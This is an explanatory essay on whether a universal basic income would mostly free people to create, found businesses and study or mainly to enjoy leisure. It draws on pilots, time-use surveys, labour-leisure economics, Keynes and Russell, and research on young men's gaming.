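# Would a universal basic income lead most people to create, start businesses and learn, or mainly to consume leisure?

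## What the question asks and how use of time is measured

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no test of income and no duty to work. According to Stanford's *What is Basic Income?*, Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 that every citizen receive a lump sum at adulthood, and in the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman defended a related policy, the negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes. Much of the debate since then has been about cost and poverty, but part of it is about how people would use their time. Supporters often say that people who no longer had to earn a living would make art, start businesses and educate themselves. Critics expect most of them to watch TV, scroll on their phones and play games.

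### Universal and guaranteed incomes

The usual definition of a UBI comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that studies and promotes the idea. BIEN's *About basic income* defines it as a regular cash payment made to everyone, as individuals rather than households, without a means test or a requirement to work or look for work. The definition sets no amount, and Torry (2024) points out in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea* that it also doesn't specify who counts as everyone or how often payments must come. Ten dollars a year could therefore qualify, though it would be too little to let anyone stop working. In this debate people usually mean a full UBI, which pays enough to live on.

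A guaranteed-income pilot is a trial that pays unconditional cash to a selected group, usually poor, for a limited time. Journalists and politicians often call these trials UBI. The IMF (2018) noted how little they have in common: Finland paid a selected group of unemployed people for a short time, a project in Kenya planned to pay adults for 12 years, and another in California chose households at random. People in a short pilot have good reason to keep a job because they know the money will stop. Most of their friends and relatives still work the usual hours, and nobody around them pays a new tax to fund the trial. For these reasons, they might behave differently from people who had a UBI for life.

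No country has paid a full UBI. The World Bank (2020) counted only two, Mongolia and Iran, that had run any national UBI, both for a short period. Iran's payments came to 29 percent of median household income, or about $1.50 a day for each person, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). A report on that scheme found no evidence that people worked less, but the state struggled to afford it and millions later lost the payments. The Marshall Islands started a national UBI in November 2025. Its government pays citizens about $200 a quarter, whatever their age, sex, occupation or income, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*. *Beyond Cash*, by Nematova and Ryu, reports that by August 2026 the payment reached 40,714 people, at $215.85 each. That is a little over two dollars a day, in a country with high prices and a heavy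 reliance on imports. Nematova and Ryu hope the money might give young people room to train or open a small business, but they leave open whether it does.

### Why the question is live in 2026

American interest in UBI revived around 2016, mostly because of fear of automation, according to Stanford's account. Ten years later, the heads of several AI companies expect, or at least plan for, large job losses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, which he calls undesirable and wants to prevent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects that if this happens, a significant share of the labour force will need long-term income support. He names a UBI as one way to provide it, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. The company's own framework, Anthropic's *Policy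 on the AI Exponential*, is more cautious. It puts expanded unemployment insurance first in a milder scenario and lists basic income among several options for unprecedented unemployment.

Amodei thinks that people's need for meaning and purpose is "ultimately more important" than the money, and that policy cannot meet it directly. He is still hopeful that people can meet this need, and observes that they devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing even though machines do all of these better.

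Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, went further in a post of 17 April 2026, calling for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid in federal cheques and arguing that robots would produce so many goods that prices would not rise. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reprinted the post and disputed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk has also predicted that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years, and that people will then take jobs because they like them, as they now grow vegetables in the back yard.

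Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the end of April 2026 that he could "no longer believe in universal basic income as much as" he once did (quoted in Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). He now prefers collective ownership of shares or computing power. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, interprets this more narrowly, to mean that fixed cash payments alone will not be enough. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, The Decoder reported.

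Governments have begun to join the debate over basic income. According to Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, long cautious about the idea, has said it deserves serious consideration. The forecast behind the German discussion is fairly mild. The head of the federal employment agency thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, while a similar number of new ones may appear.

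Ten years earlier, Altman gave the dispute about free time its best-known wording. In January 2016 he was president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, and he wanted to fund a five-year American trial. In *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), he asked, "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" He also asked whether recipients would be happy and fulfilled, and whether overall they would create more economic value than they received. He was especially interested in a mix of people chosen at random and people who were "driven and talented" but came from poor backgrounds. Results from the second group would be weak evidence of how most people would use a basic income.

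Altman did not regard the video games as a failure. In BuzzFeed News' *A Marxist Social Policy Is Gaining Ground In Silicon Valley*, he agreed that more play would be okay. In Business Insider's *The inside story of one man's mission*, he said that if society has the resources, people should be free to play games all day, read books or make art, and nobody should pass moral judgment on the choice. Evidence about behaviour can settle what people would do with the time, but not what they ought to do with it.

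### What a grant does to hours of work

A UBI gives people money. It gives them time only if they then work less. Economists analyse that choice with the labour-leisure model. A person has T hours to divide between paid work and everything else. Let w be the hourly wage and l the time not worked. The person earns w(T − l), and with a grant of G can consume

c = w(T − l) + G

Rearranging the terms gives c + wl = wT + G. The right-hand side is what the person could spend by working every available hour. The person uses it to "buy" goods and free time, and the price of a free hour is w, the consumption lost by not working. A grant raises the total without changing that price, so it has only an income effect, meaning the change in hours worked that comes from being richer at the same wage. People who get richer usually want more of most things, including free time, so l goes up.

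In an invented example, T is 100 waking hours a week, w is $20 an hour, and a person always spends 60 percent of the total on free time. Without a grant, the total is $2,000, so the person takes 60 free hours, works 40 and consumes $800. With a grant of $200 a week, the total is $2,200, so the person takes 66 free hours, works 34 and consumes $880. The grant therefore adds $120 of free time and $80 of goods. Real people seem to react less. In the OpenResearch study, the American trial that grew out of Altman's call, a grant of $1,000 a month cut work by only 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week (cited in Mureithi 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*).

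Somebody has to pay for a UBI, and the tax changes the sum. With a tax at rate t on earnings, the equation becomes

c = (1 − t)w(T − l) + G

Taking an hour off now means giving up only (1 − t)w in pay, so people take more time off, which economists call the substitution effect. The tax also makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more. For someone who pays exactly as much tax as the grant returns, the two transfers cancel out and only the substitution effect remains. Suppose everybody is like the worker above and they fund their own $200 grants through a wage tax, which has to be about 32 percent. Each keeps roughly $13.60 of every $20 earned and works about 31 hours, fewer than the 34 with a grant from outside. Each consumes about $623, down from the original $800.

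In a real country, high earners would pay more in tax than they received from a UBI, and low earners would pay less, so the effects would differ from person to person. They would also depend on how the UBI was funded. Taxes on companies or capital gains, which Amodei suggests, do not directly lower take-home pay for an hour of work, so a UBI funded this way is closer to the pure grant. A pilot funded by donations tests the grant without any tax.

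The model also assumes that people have paid work they could cut back on. If AI left some people with no paid work available, l would equal T for them, and a UBI would replace their pay but would not have caused their free time.

The model has a larger gap for this question, because l combines writing a novel, playing video games, watching television, cooking and sleeping. To tell these activities apart, researchers need a record of how people spend their days.

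### How a time diary works

A time diary is a survey in which people list everything they did over one day and how long each activity took. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is the standard American source. Interviewers pick one person aged 15 or over at random from each sampled household and telephone that person once. The person goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and says how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, where they were and who was with them. Coders then assign each activity a six-digit code within one of 17 major categories. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. A quarter described a Saturday and a quarter a Sunday, and statisticians weight the answers to represent an average day.

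The activities in a time diary must add up to 24 hours, so people can't report an extra hour at the piano without taking it from something else. This is a great advantage over asking them how much they read or paint in a week.

The method has limits that matter here:

- **Only the main activity counts.** If someone reports doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and takes the first mentioned if the person cannot say. The survey collects no other information on simultaneous activities, except for looking after children under 13. A cook who follows a language course on headphones therefore appears only as a cook. The error runs the other way as well, since a phone in the hand during a film, or a television that plays through the housework, also disappears.
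- **Each person reports one day.** Imagine a town where everyone paints for two hours a week, on whatever day suits them, and another where one person in seven paints for two hours every day. Diaries from both towns would show one person in seven painting on an average day, and an average of 17 minutes per head. They could not tell a town of occasional painters from a town with a few devoted ones.
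- **Purpose is mostly missing.** The diary has a code for what people did, and seldom a reason. The published figure for games and leisure computer use, for instance, combines board games, video games, social media and other computer use for leisure. Someone who edits a short film for fun on a laptop could easily end up in the same total as someone who scrolls.
- **Rare activities leave few diaries.** If one person in a hundred writes fiction on a given day, a sample of 6,100 yields about 60 writers, which is too few to say much about any group of them.

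### Sorting the day

Apart from sleep, meals and washing, a day divides roughly into paid work, home production and care, productive use, and leisure consumption. Home production and care covers unpaid housework, repairs, shopping and similar work for one's own household, as well as looking after children and adults. Productive use is free time spent making art, building a business or learning, whether paid or unpaid. Leisure consumption is free time spent on enjoyment, without aiming to make something or gain a skill. In the 2025 American diaries, leisure and sports took 5.2 hours of the average day, half of it television. "Consumption" is not meant as a criticism, since it includes things like an evening with friends, which many people would rank above anything they make.

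Some ordinary activities, such as gardening, are hard to classify. The Bureau counts lawn and garden care as a household activity, along with cooking and vehicle repair. A common test in economics is whether you could pay someone else to do the activity and still get what you wanted from it. You could hire a gardener to mow the lawn, so mowing counts as home production. The backyard vegetable grower in Musk's example could buy vegetables in a shop but grows them for the sake of growing them, which looks more like leisure. Someone who breeds new roses is trying to create a product, so their gardening counts as productive use.

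Reading a novel on the sofa is leisure, and reading a textbook for an exam is learning. Watching a how-to video can be home production for someone who then fixes a tap, learning for an apprentice joiner, or leisure for the many viewers who will never pick up a tool. Playing the guitar can be learning when the player practises a hard passage, creative work when they write a song, or leisure when they play old favourites after dinner.

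The Bureau counts anyone who did any work in their own business in the past week as employed. A cashier who uses a UBI to leave the supermarket and open a bakery might therefore report as many working hours as before. A researcher who looked only at free time would then miss the change that supporters of a UBI predict.

Time diaries seldom settle such cases, so researchers can count the doubtful hours both ways. If 10 percent of free hours clearly go into making or learning and another 20 percent are doubtful, the productive share is between 10 and 30 percent. The right figure depends on what people had in mind, which diary codes don't record.

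### Hours, people and value

Even with perfect records, the answer depends on whether one counts hours, people or the value of what they make. Suppose that 100 people each gain ten free hours a week, and ten of them spend all of it making things while the other ninety watch television. Making things then takes up 100 of the 1,000 new hours and involves ten of the 100 people, so both shares are 10 percent. Neither percentage determines the value of what those ten people make, which may be tiny or very large.

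The first two measures agree here only because nobody mixes activities. If the ninety instead watched television for nine and a half hours and spent the last half hour on a drawing or a home-made video, all 100 people would make something, but only 145 of the 1,000 hours, or 14.5 percent, would go to making things. The value of what people make would probably change little, and most of it would still come from the original ten. Supporters of a UBI could then truthfully say that everyone creates, and critics that people mainly watch television.

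| Measure | Ten make, ninety watch | Ninety also make for half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who make something | 10% | 100% |
| Share of new hours spent making | 10% | 14.5% |
| Value of what people make | All from ten people; size unknown | Nearly all from the same ten; size unknown |

If the ten hours came out of jobs that paid $20 an hour, the 100 people gave up $20,000 of pay a week. In the original example, the makers' 100 hours would have to be worth $200 each to replace it. One successful program or song could be worth that much, unlike a shed full of unsold chairs. The television hours have value too. In the labour-leisure model, people who choose a free hour over an hour's pay must think it worth at least what they would have taken home.

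Altman's question about video games concerns hours or people, while his question about whether recipients create more than they receive concerns value, and the two could easily have opposite answers. Time diaries measure the share of hours spent on an activity fairly directly. They show the share of people who do it only on a single day, so they miss most people who paint once a month. They don't measure value, so researchers have to use sales, audiences or the survival of new firms.

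## The case that most people would create, start businesses and learn

Supporters who expect a UBI to release talent usually argue that many people already have something they would rather be doing but can't because they have to pay rent. Before a Swiss vote on a basic income in June 2016, campaigners unrolled a giant poster in Geneva with the question "What would you do if your income were taken care of?" People wrote answers on billboards around the country, including "Study quantum physics" and "Make a feature film", according to AFP's report *Money for nothing?* (2016). A voter in Bern told Fortune (2016) that being useful is a human need, and that people might be even more productive if nobody forced them to be.

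The best-known American version of this argument comes from Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. In *The Freedom Dividend*, on his campaign site, he proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. He wrote that this would enable all Americans to "educate themselves, start businesses, be more creative", as well as pay their bills and look after relatives.

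### How a basic income might help

Part of the argument is about risk. In *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, Yang's campaign argued that a UBI would cover a founder's basic needs in the lean early days of a company and provide a safety net if it failed. An invented example shows how this could change a decision. A worker earns $30,000 a year and could instead open a business that would bring in either $120,000 or $5,000, with equal chances. Economists often model a cautious person as someone who values every doubling of income equally. To such a person, the gamble is worth the square root of the two incomes multiplied together:

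√(120,000 × 5,000) ≈ $24,500

That is less than $30,000, so the worker keeps the job. A grant of $12,000 a year, ignoring the tax that pays for it, raises the job to $42,000 and the gamble to

√(132,000 × 17,000) ≈ $47,400

With the grant, the worker opens the business. The grant adds the same amount to every outcome, but it matters most after a failure, when it more than triples the worker's income. If success would bring in only $60,000, the gamble would be worth about $35,000 to the worker even with the grant, and the worker wouldn't take it. A grant can therefore lead people to pursue a promising project they already have, but it doesn't create projects for people who have none.

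Money also pays for fees, tools and time. At $20 an hour, $1,000 a month would replace the pay for about eleven and a half hours of work a week, enough time to take a serious evening course or write a good part of a novel. But Yang did not expect people to cut their hours. His campaign claimed that only new mothers and children in school work less when they receive cash, and that at $12,000 a year people "will still need to get out there and work". This claim counters the charge of laziness, but it weakens the argument that a basic income would free up time. If almost nobody works less, any extra painting or studying has to come out of the free time people already have.

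An income that doesn't depend on an employer also makes it easier to refuse a bad job. Yang's campaign argued that workers could turn down exploitative wages and that fewer would stay in jobs that didn't suit them. Someone could give up night shifts to attend classes, or take lower-paid work closer to a craft they want to master. Susann Fiedler, a behavioural economist who co-led a German trial that paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, said that even having the option to leave changes how people experience their work (WU Vienna, 2026). In this trial, that option made people feel better about work. However, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that recipients did not change jobs more often than the control group, which surprised the researchers.

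### Motives that don't depend on pay

This case assumes that people want to make and master things when nobody pays them to. The main psychological theory behind that assumption is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. They distinguish intrinsic motivation (doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable) from extrinsic motivation (doing it for a separate result such as pay). They hold that people have basic needs for autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (becoming good at things) and relatedness (connection with others). People tend to keep up activities that meet these needs, even without a reward.

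In an experiment published in 1971, Deci gave students a puzzle made of blocks to assemble into shapes over three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them for each shape they completed. During a break in each session, he left the room, and the students could continue with the puzzle or read magazines. After the pay stopped, the paid students spent less of the break on the puzzle than they had in the first session, while the others spent slightly more. Only 24 students took part, but in 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that rewards for doing an interesting task tended to reduce people's later interest in it. Rewards that did not depend on doing the task did not have this effect. This is encouraging for supporters of a UBI, because people would receive the money without having to do any task.

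Self-determination theory gives good reason to expect that people with free time would do absorbing things, but weaker reason to expect that they would choose art or study over games, or make something other people could use. In 2006 Ryan and two colleagues applied the theory to video games and found that people enjoyed a game more, and wanted to play it again, when it gave them feelings of autonomy and competence. A person can satisfy a desire for mastery by playing a difficult game for years.

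### Keynes and Russell

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would live between four and eight times as well as in his day. He thought people might always want to outdo their neighbours, but could satisfy the needs they feel whatever others have, and would then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes". Humanity would face its permanent problem of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

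Keynes looked forward to this with dread as well as hope, because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". His evidence was the rich of his own day. He described well-off wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks and who could find nothing more amusing to do. He thought most people with an independent income and no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to solve the problem. Their example is awkward for supporters of a UBI, because they had permanent security and far more money than any government proposes to pay.

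Keynes still felt sure that "with a little more experience" people would use their freedom quite differently from the rich. Meanwhile, he thought, a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's need for some work. He gave little reason for his confidence beyond the hope that habits would change gradually, and people in rich countries never got the fifteen-hour week in which to practise. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. Keynes admired people who could take "direct enjoyment in things", and a time diary would record much of what they did as leisure. He did not predict that most people would become novelists or founders.

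The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought people would return to active pastimes if work did not tire them out. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he proposed a four-hour working day that would entitle everyone to the necessities and basic comforts of life. Unlike a UBI, this would still require people to work. Russell admitted that the pleasures of city people had become "mainly passive", such as the cinema, football matches and the radio, but he thought this was because work used up their active energies. If he was right, people who stop work while still healthy should spend less of their free time on passive entertainment.

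Russell thought people would need education as well as free time. He called the wise use of leisure "a product of civilization and education", and he wanted schools to develop the tastes it requires. He also conceded that someone who had worked long hours all their life would be bored if they suddenly became idle. His claim is therefore hard to test with today's adults, most of whom have had neither the education nor the years of shorter hours he had in mind.

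Russell expected that every painter would be able to paint without starving and that young writers would no longer have to write sensational books for money. But he predicted only that "at least one per cent" of people would probably devote their spare time to work of public importance. He expected the rest to be happier, kinder and less warlike. Supporters who think a productive minority is enough can cite him, but his forecast gives little support to the claim that most people would produce something.

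Later campaigners often cite thinkers who had private incomes. Quartz's *Universal basic income wouldn't make people lazy* points to Charles Darwin and René Descartes, whose family money freed them from earning a living, and predicts that a UBI would extend that freedom to people born without wealth. Russell had earlier credited the old leisure class with "nearly the whole of what we call civilization", but he added that for one Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything cleverer than fox-hunting. These famous examples therefore cannot show how most people with private incomes spent their time.

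### Watching as an apprenticeship

Scott Santens, an American writer who campaigns for basic income, accepts that many people would watch TV and play video games, but disputes that this is a waste. His article *With UBI, won't people just watch TV and play video games?* gives the example of the film director Quentin Tarantino, who left school, worked in a video shop and watched many films. Others could easily have thought he was wasting his life, but he was learning his trade. Santens's "Tarantino Argument" is that nobody can know for certain that what a person is doing has no value and never will. He makes the same point about games, citing the professional player Johan Sundstein, who had won $6.5 million by April 2020.

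Santens is right that a diary can miss this kind of learning, because a future director's thousandth film looks the same in it as anyone else's evening of television. But it is possible to know roughly how many people will succeed without knowing which ones, just as we can predict that most lottery tickets will lose without knowing which will win. To show that heavy watching is often an apprenticeship, Santens would need to know what share of heavy watchers go on to make films, and he gives only the cases that turned out well.

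Following Russell, he also argues that producing films has no value if watching them has none. Yang took a similar view when someone suggested that people might make poor choices. He replied that if you spend the first month's money on a big television, that is your decision, and you might choose differently next month (WNYC's *A Game Changer*). These are good reasons not to look down on leisure, but they don't support the prediction that most people would create.

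### What people say they would do

In January 2016 the polling firm DemoSCOPE published a survey of 1,076 people in Switzerland. BIEN (2016) reported that 54 percent would like to pursue further education if they had a basic income, 53 percent would spend more time with their families, 40 percent would volunteer more and 22 percent would want to start a business or become self-employed. Only 2 percent said they would stop working, and another 8 percent would "rather" stop. About a third thought that other people would stop. The promoters of the Swiss initiative commissioned the poll, according to The Standard, a New Zealand political blog. The percentages show how many people would do each activity, not how many hours they would spend on it.

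Maximilian Linek, a doctoral researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, tried to measure in hours how people intended to use their time with a basic income. In October 2018 the German charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which campaigns for a basic income and raffles payments of €1,000 a month for a year, emailed his questionnaire to its 618,172 registered users. In *Time Use with Basic Income* (2020), Linek analysed the answers of 72,134 people living in Germany.

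The survey software randomly assigned each person to one of 14 groups. Twelve groups imagined a basic income, each with a different combination of amount (€500, €1,000 or €1,500 a month), duration (one or five years) and recipient (only the respondent, or all citizens). They then stated how many more or fewer hours they would spend on each of seven activities in a normal week. A control group answered the same question about their current situation, with no basic income. The last group reported how they currently spent their time.

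Linek needed the control group because people overestimate how much they will change. Even with no new money, people in that group intended to work less and do more of everything else. Their planned changes added up to about 11 extra hours a week, which would have had to come from sleep, meals or other activities the survey left out. Linek therefore subtracted the control group's intentions from those of the other groups. If people with an imaginary basic income planned three more hours of study and the control group planned two, he would attribute one hour to the basic income.

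| Activity | Average intended change, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Paid work | Down 1.35 hours a week |
| Education | Up |
| Volunteering | Up |
| Care for others | Up, but not clearly distinguishable from chance |
| Sport | Down |
| Leisure with partner or friends | Down |
| Time for oneself and hobbies | Down |

The changes were small. The 1.35-hour reduction was 5 percent of an average 27-hour working week. Even with €1,500 a month, the reduction was 2.5 hours, or 9 percent. That amount raised intended volunteering by 32 percent and education by 12 percent, but this added little time because respondents spent less than ten hours a week on education, volunteering and sport combined. A basic income of €500 had no reliable positive effect on any activity. The effects were the same whether the respondent alone or the whole country received the money, perhaps because people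 did not try to imagine how society would change.

The pattern seems to support the optimists, because people leaned towards learning and helping. But it is odd that they would work less and also spend less time on sport, friends and hobbies. Linek suspects that the control group was even more over-optimistic than the others, in which case he subtracted too much. He also suggests that people might feel responsible for using the community's money well, which could change how they live or only their answers to a questionnaire.

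Also, only one of the three things that supporters promise, education, has its own category among the seven. Someone who wanted to paint would probably have to tick "time for yourself / hobbies", which also included watching television, and someone who wanted to open a shop would probably count it as paid work.

### Would they do it?

There are good reasons to doubt stated intentions, and Linek raises some of them himself. His respondents had signed up with a charity that promotes basic income, and 74 percent of them read, heard or talked about the idea at least once a month. Their answers about how they would use their time did not have to add up to a possible week. It is also much easier to say you would study for four more hours than to find a course, arrange childcare and keep attending, and Linek notes that people may ignore such difficulties when they state their plans.

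He replies that the control group removes most of the exaggeration. As evidence, he reports that an imaginary basic income had about the same effect on people who usually carried out their plans as on people who usually did not. He also cites research by DellaVigna and Pope, who found that average forecasts matched experimental results well. Those forecasters were predicting other people's behaviour, though, which may be easier than being honest about one's own.

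The German trial that Fiedler co-led offers a rough check on these intentions, since Mein Grundeinkommen also ran it and the monthly sum fell within the range Linek tested. Bernhard and colleagues found that recipients' reported working hours fell by about 1.3 a week, very close to Linek's average. Enrolment in training or education rose by about 3 percent, the same direction as the intentions. Jürgen Schupp, the trial's scientific lead, told UBIE, a European basic income network, that he had expected more self-employment and volunteering, but neither rose significantly. WU Vienna reported that the public and academic experts had both greatly overestimated how much recipients would cut back on work. People seem to overestimate both how many others would quit their jobs and how much they themselves would take on.

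Defenders can fairly answer that 107 recipients are too few to reveal a modest rise in volunteering or new businesses. Schupp made this point himself and added that the pandemic may have led people to keep the money as a reserve instead of trying something new. Three years may also be too short to change habits formed over decades.

In an essay for BIEN, one supporter of basic income doubts that pilots can show its long-term effects, because participants may already be used to full-time work. People who received the money from youth might behave very differently. The writer had a similar experience, living from college onwards on scholarships and stipends that did not depend on a job. The writer says the money did not feel liberating because it had always been there, and that "it doesn't spur one to better oneself". This security let the writer spend years taking whatever classes seemed interesting,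 rather than playing video games all day, but the writer admits to having made "no great social contributions".

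## The case that most freed time would go to leisure

Most people already have several free hours a day, and this prediction starts from how they spend them. Economists infer what people want from what they choose when other options are open to them, an approach called revealed preference. Someone with a free evening could practise the piano, plan a business or read a chemistry textbook. If they watch television instead, night after night, they prefer television at that hour, even if they tell a pollster otherwise. Television already takes up half of Americans' leisure time, so a good first guess is that it would also fill much of another free hour.

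The argument is strongest against the claim that rent keeps people from making art or learning. A notebook costs a dollar or two, libraries lend textbooks for free, and anyone who wants to write songs can start this evening. The argument is less convincing for business, because starting a bakery takes money and whole working days. How a cashier spends her evenings is weak evidence of whether she would open a bakery if she had a guaranteed income.

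People also tire of things, so someone who has watched three hours of television may pick up a guitar instead of watching a fourth. To predict a UBI's effects, we need to know how people spend an additional free hour, which could differ a lot from how they spend the average one.

### Leisure luxuries

Economists describe this with an Engel curve, after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, who found that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food. The same idea works for time:

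log h_i = a_i + b_i log H

Here h_i is the time a person spends on activity i, and H is their total free time. The constant a_i reflects how popular the activity is, and b_i is the percentage by which time on it grows when total free time grows by one percent. As free time grows, the activity's share of it stays the same if b_i is 1, shrinks if b_i is below 1, and grows if b_i is above 1. Economists call an activity with b_i above 1 a leisure luxury, whatever its price, so a free phone game can be one.

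Suppose someone has 60 free hours a week and spends six on games and six with friends, and b_i is 2.5 for games and 0.5 for friends. If free time rises by 10 percent, to 66 hours, gaming rises to 6 × 1.1^2.5, or about 7.6 hours, and time with friends to 6 × 1.1^0.5, or about 6.3. Each activity took up 10 percent of the original hours, but gaming takes up about 27 percent of the six new hours and time with friends about 5 percent. For small changes, an activity's share of added free time is b_i times its share of existing free time.

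Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, derive this curve from a model in which each further hour of an activity brings less enjoyment than the one before. Enjoyment falls faster for some activities than for others. People who divide their time well put most of any new time into the activities where it falls slowly, so those are the leisure luxuries.

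### Young men and computer games

Aguiar and his co-authors estimated these curves from the American Time Use Survey for 2004 to 2017, concentrating on men aged 21 to 30. Each man described only one day, so they averaged the diaries of men with similar education, industry and region in the same period. They then compared how groups with more and less free time divided it. They argue that much of the variation in free time came from the recession that began in 2007, which hit some states and industries harder than others. The method would fail if the groups with more free time were also the ones who liked games most.

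The table gives their main estimates of b_i. The last two columns show these estimates applied to young men's free time in 2014–17. The minutes add up to slightly more than 60, partly because of rounding.

| Activity | b_i | Minutes of the average free hour | Minutes of the next free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational computing, including games and social media | 2.48 | 6 | 14 |
| Television, films and streaming | 1.19 | 15 | 18 |
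| Sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day | 0.76 | 25 | 19 |
| Socialising | 0.46 | 7 | 3 |
| Other leisure, such as reading, exercise and hobbies | 0.97 | 8 | 7 |

These men spent about a third of their free time on screens and would spend about half of an additional free hour on them. Hobbies and reading would take roughly the same share as before. This is a stronger claim than the one about evenings, because it suggests that extra time makes people's leisure more passive or playful.

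The estimate for computing is less certain than the others. When the economists compared men only with others from the same industry, b_i fell to 1.53, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. They explain that this comparison separates out men who had been out of work for at least a year, who had the most free time and spent a larger share of it on computers. For older men and for women, the main estimates were between about 1.4 and 1.8, so computing was a milder luxury for most adults than for men in their twenties.

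The curves also describe only how people divide their leisure time. The researchers counted classes, homework and paid work, including work in one's own business, separately from leisure. The curves can therefore show that gaming would grow faster than hobbies, but not how many freed hours would go to a degree or a start-up.

### Did games pull young men out of work?

Aguiar and his colleagues studied whether better games had reduced work. Young men's recreational computing rose from 3.3 hours a week in 2004–7 to 6.1 in 2014–17, or about 60 percent on the logarithmic scale the economists use. Part of this rise would have happened anyway, because young men had more free time. To estimate that part, the economists looked at time spent on sleep, meals and personal care, which they assumed had not become more enjoyable. That time rose by 6.7 percent. Computing time responds about 3.3 times as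 strongly to extra free time, so the extra free time alone should have raised it by about 22 percent. They attribute the other 38 points to better technology, such as online multiplayer games.

They calculate that this improvement made an hour of free time 2.5 percent more valuable to young men. Using standard estimates of how people respond to wages, they conclude that it reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 percent. Actual hours fell by about 4.5 percent, so games and other computer leisure would explain nearly half of the fall, and nearly three-quarters of the difference between that fall and the one among older men. Under other plausible assumptions, the estimated reduction ranges from 1.5 to 5.2 percent. A UBI would add to the pressure to work less, since the grant would make lost pay matter less.

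Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, used the same survey and doubts that games drew men out of jobs. He found that as time spent gaming rose, time spent on television, films and streaming fell. Men who had left the labour force in the previous few months played games for 4.1 hours a week, not much more than the 3.0 hours of employed men, whereas those who had been out for longer played for 10.4. If men had been quitting in order to play, the recent leavers should have played a lot. Kimbrough thinks it became more acceptable for men without jobs to play games well into their twenties, and that employers' falling demand for these workers better explains the lost jobs.

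Abraham and Kearney (2020) also put more weight on employers. They reviewed the decline in American employment since 1999 and found that weaker demand for workers mattered most among the causes they could quantify. In the Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work*, Charles Hughes pointed out that young men in Britain and Japan play the same games, yet their employment had not fallen further behind that of older men since 2000. He also cited figures showing that young American men's weekly hours had recovered by May 2017. Aguiar and colleagues, using annual hours, still found them well below their 2007 level the following year.

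This dispute matters more for explaining unemployment than for predicting how people would use a UBI. Whether these men left work to play games or were pushed out by employers, those with the most free time spent a lot of it on screens. Switching from television to games does not support the optimists' case either, because both are leisure.

Kimbrough's figures for men living with their parents may even support the pessimists' case. In 2004–6, young men averaged about two hours of gaming a week whether or not they lived with their parents. By 2015–17, those living with their parents averaged more than six hours, and the others fewer than three. Free room and board is a little like a basic income paid by parents. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, the share of jobless young men living with a parent or close relative rose from 46 percent in 2000 to 67 percent in 2015.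 But men who live with their parents differ from other men in many ways, and Kimbrough found no such gap among young women.

Hughes reports that between 2004–7 and 2012–15, young men without jobs increased their gaming by 2.5 hours a week but cut their total leisure by 4.8 hours and spent 4.7 more hours on education and looking for work. This change favours the optimists, but part of the reason for it may be that the recession put many men out of work who were eager to return.

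### Would people behave differently without a job?

The main objection to the leisure prediction builds on Russell's point that work uses up people's active energies. An hour between dinner and bed is also too short for most serious projects. How people spend their evenings may therefore show only what they want to do after work, and they could want quite different things if a basic income were large enough to let them stop working.

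In his 1960s essay *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued that the wish to be lazy was itself a symptom of boring, alienating work. People might enjoy doing nothing for a month or two, but after that most "would beg to work", even without pay. He compared a guaranteed income to free sweets, which people would overeat for a few weeks and then stop. On this view, if people watched more television just after the first payments, that would be weak evidence of how they would spend their time in the long run.

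Fromm, however, expected the full benefits of a guaranteed income only if people also changed their habits of consumption, with less advertising and more spending on libraries, theatres and parks. He believed that industrial society had produced a passive, anxious type of person, *homo consumens*, who consumes to fill an inner emptiness, whether with cigarettes, films, lectures or art. A UBI introduced without these changes would not test his hopeful forecast.

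People who predict more leisure can answer that the Engel curves already reflect more than free evenings. Much of the variation in free time came from lost jobs, which gave men whole empty weekdays, and they still spent a disproportionate share of the extra time on computers. Kimbrough also found that the long-term jobless played games the most and recent leavers the least, the opposite of what we would expect if men gorged on games and then tired of them, as with sweets. Aguiar and his colleagues suggest this is because players build up skill and perhaps a habit, so games may become more attractive with practice.

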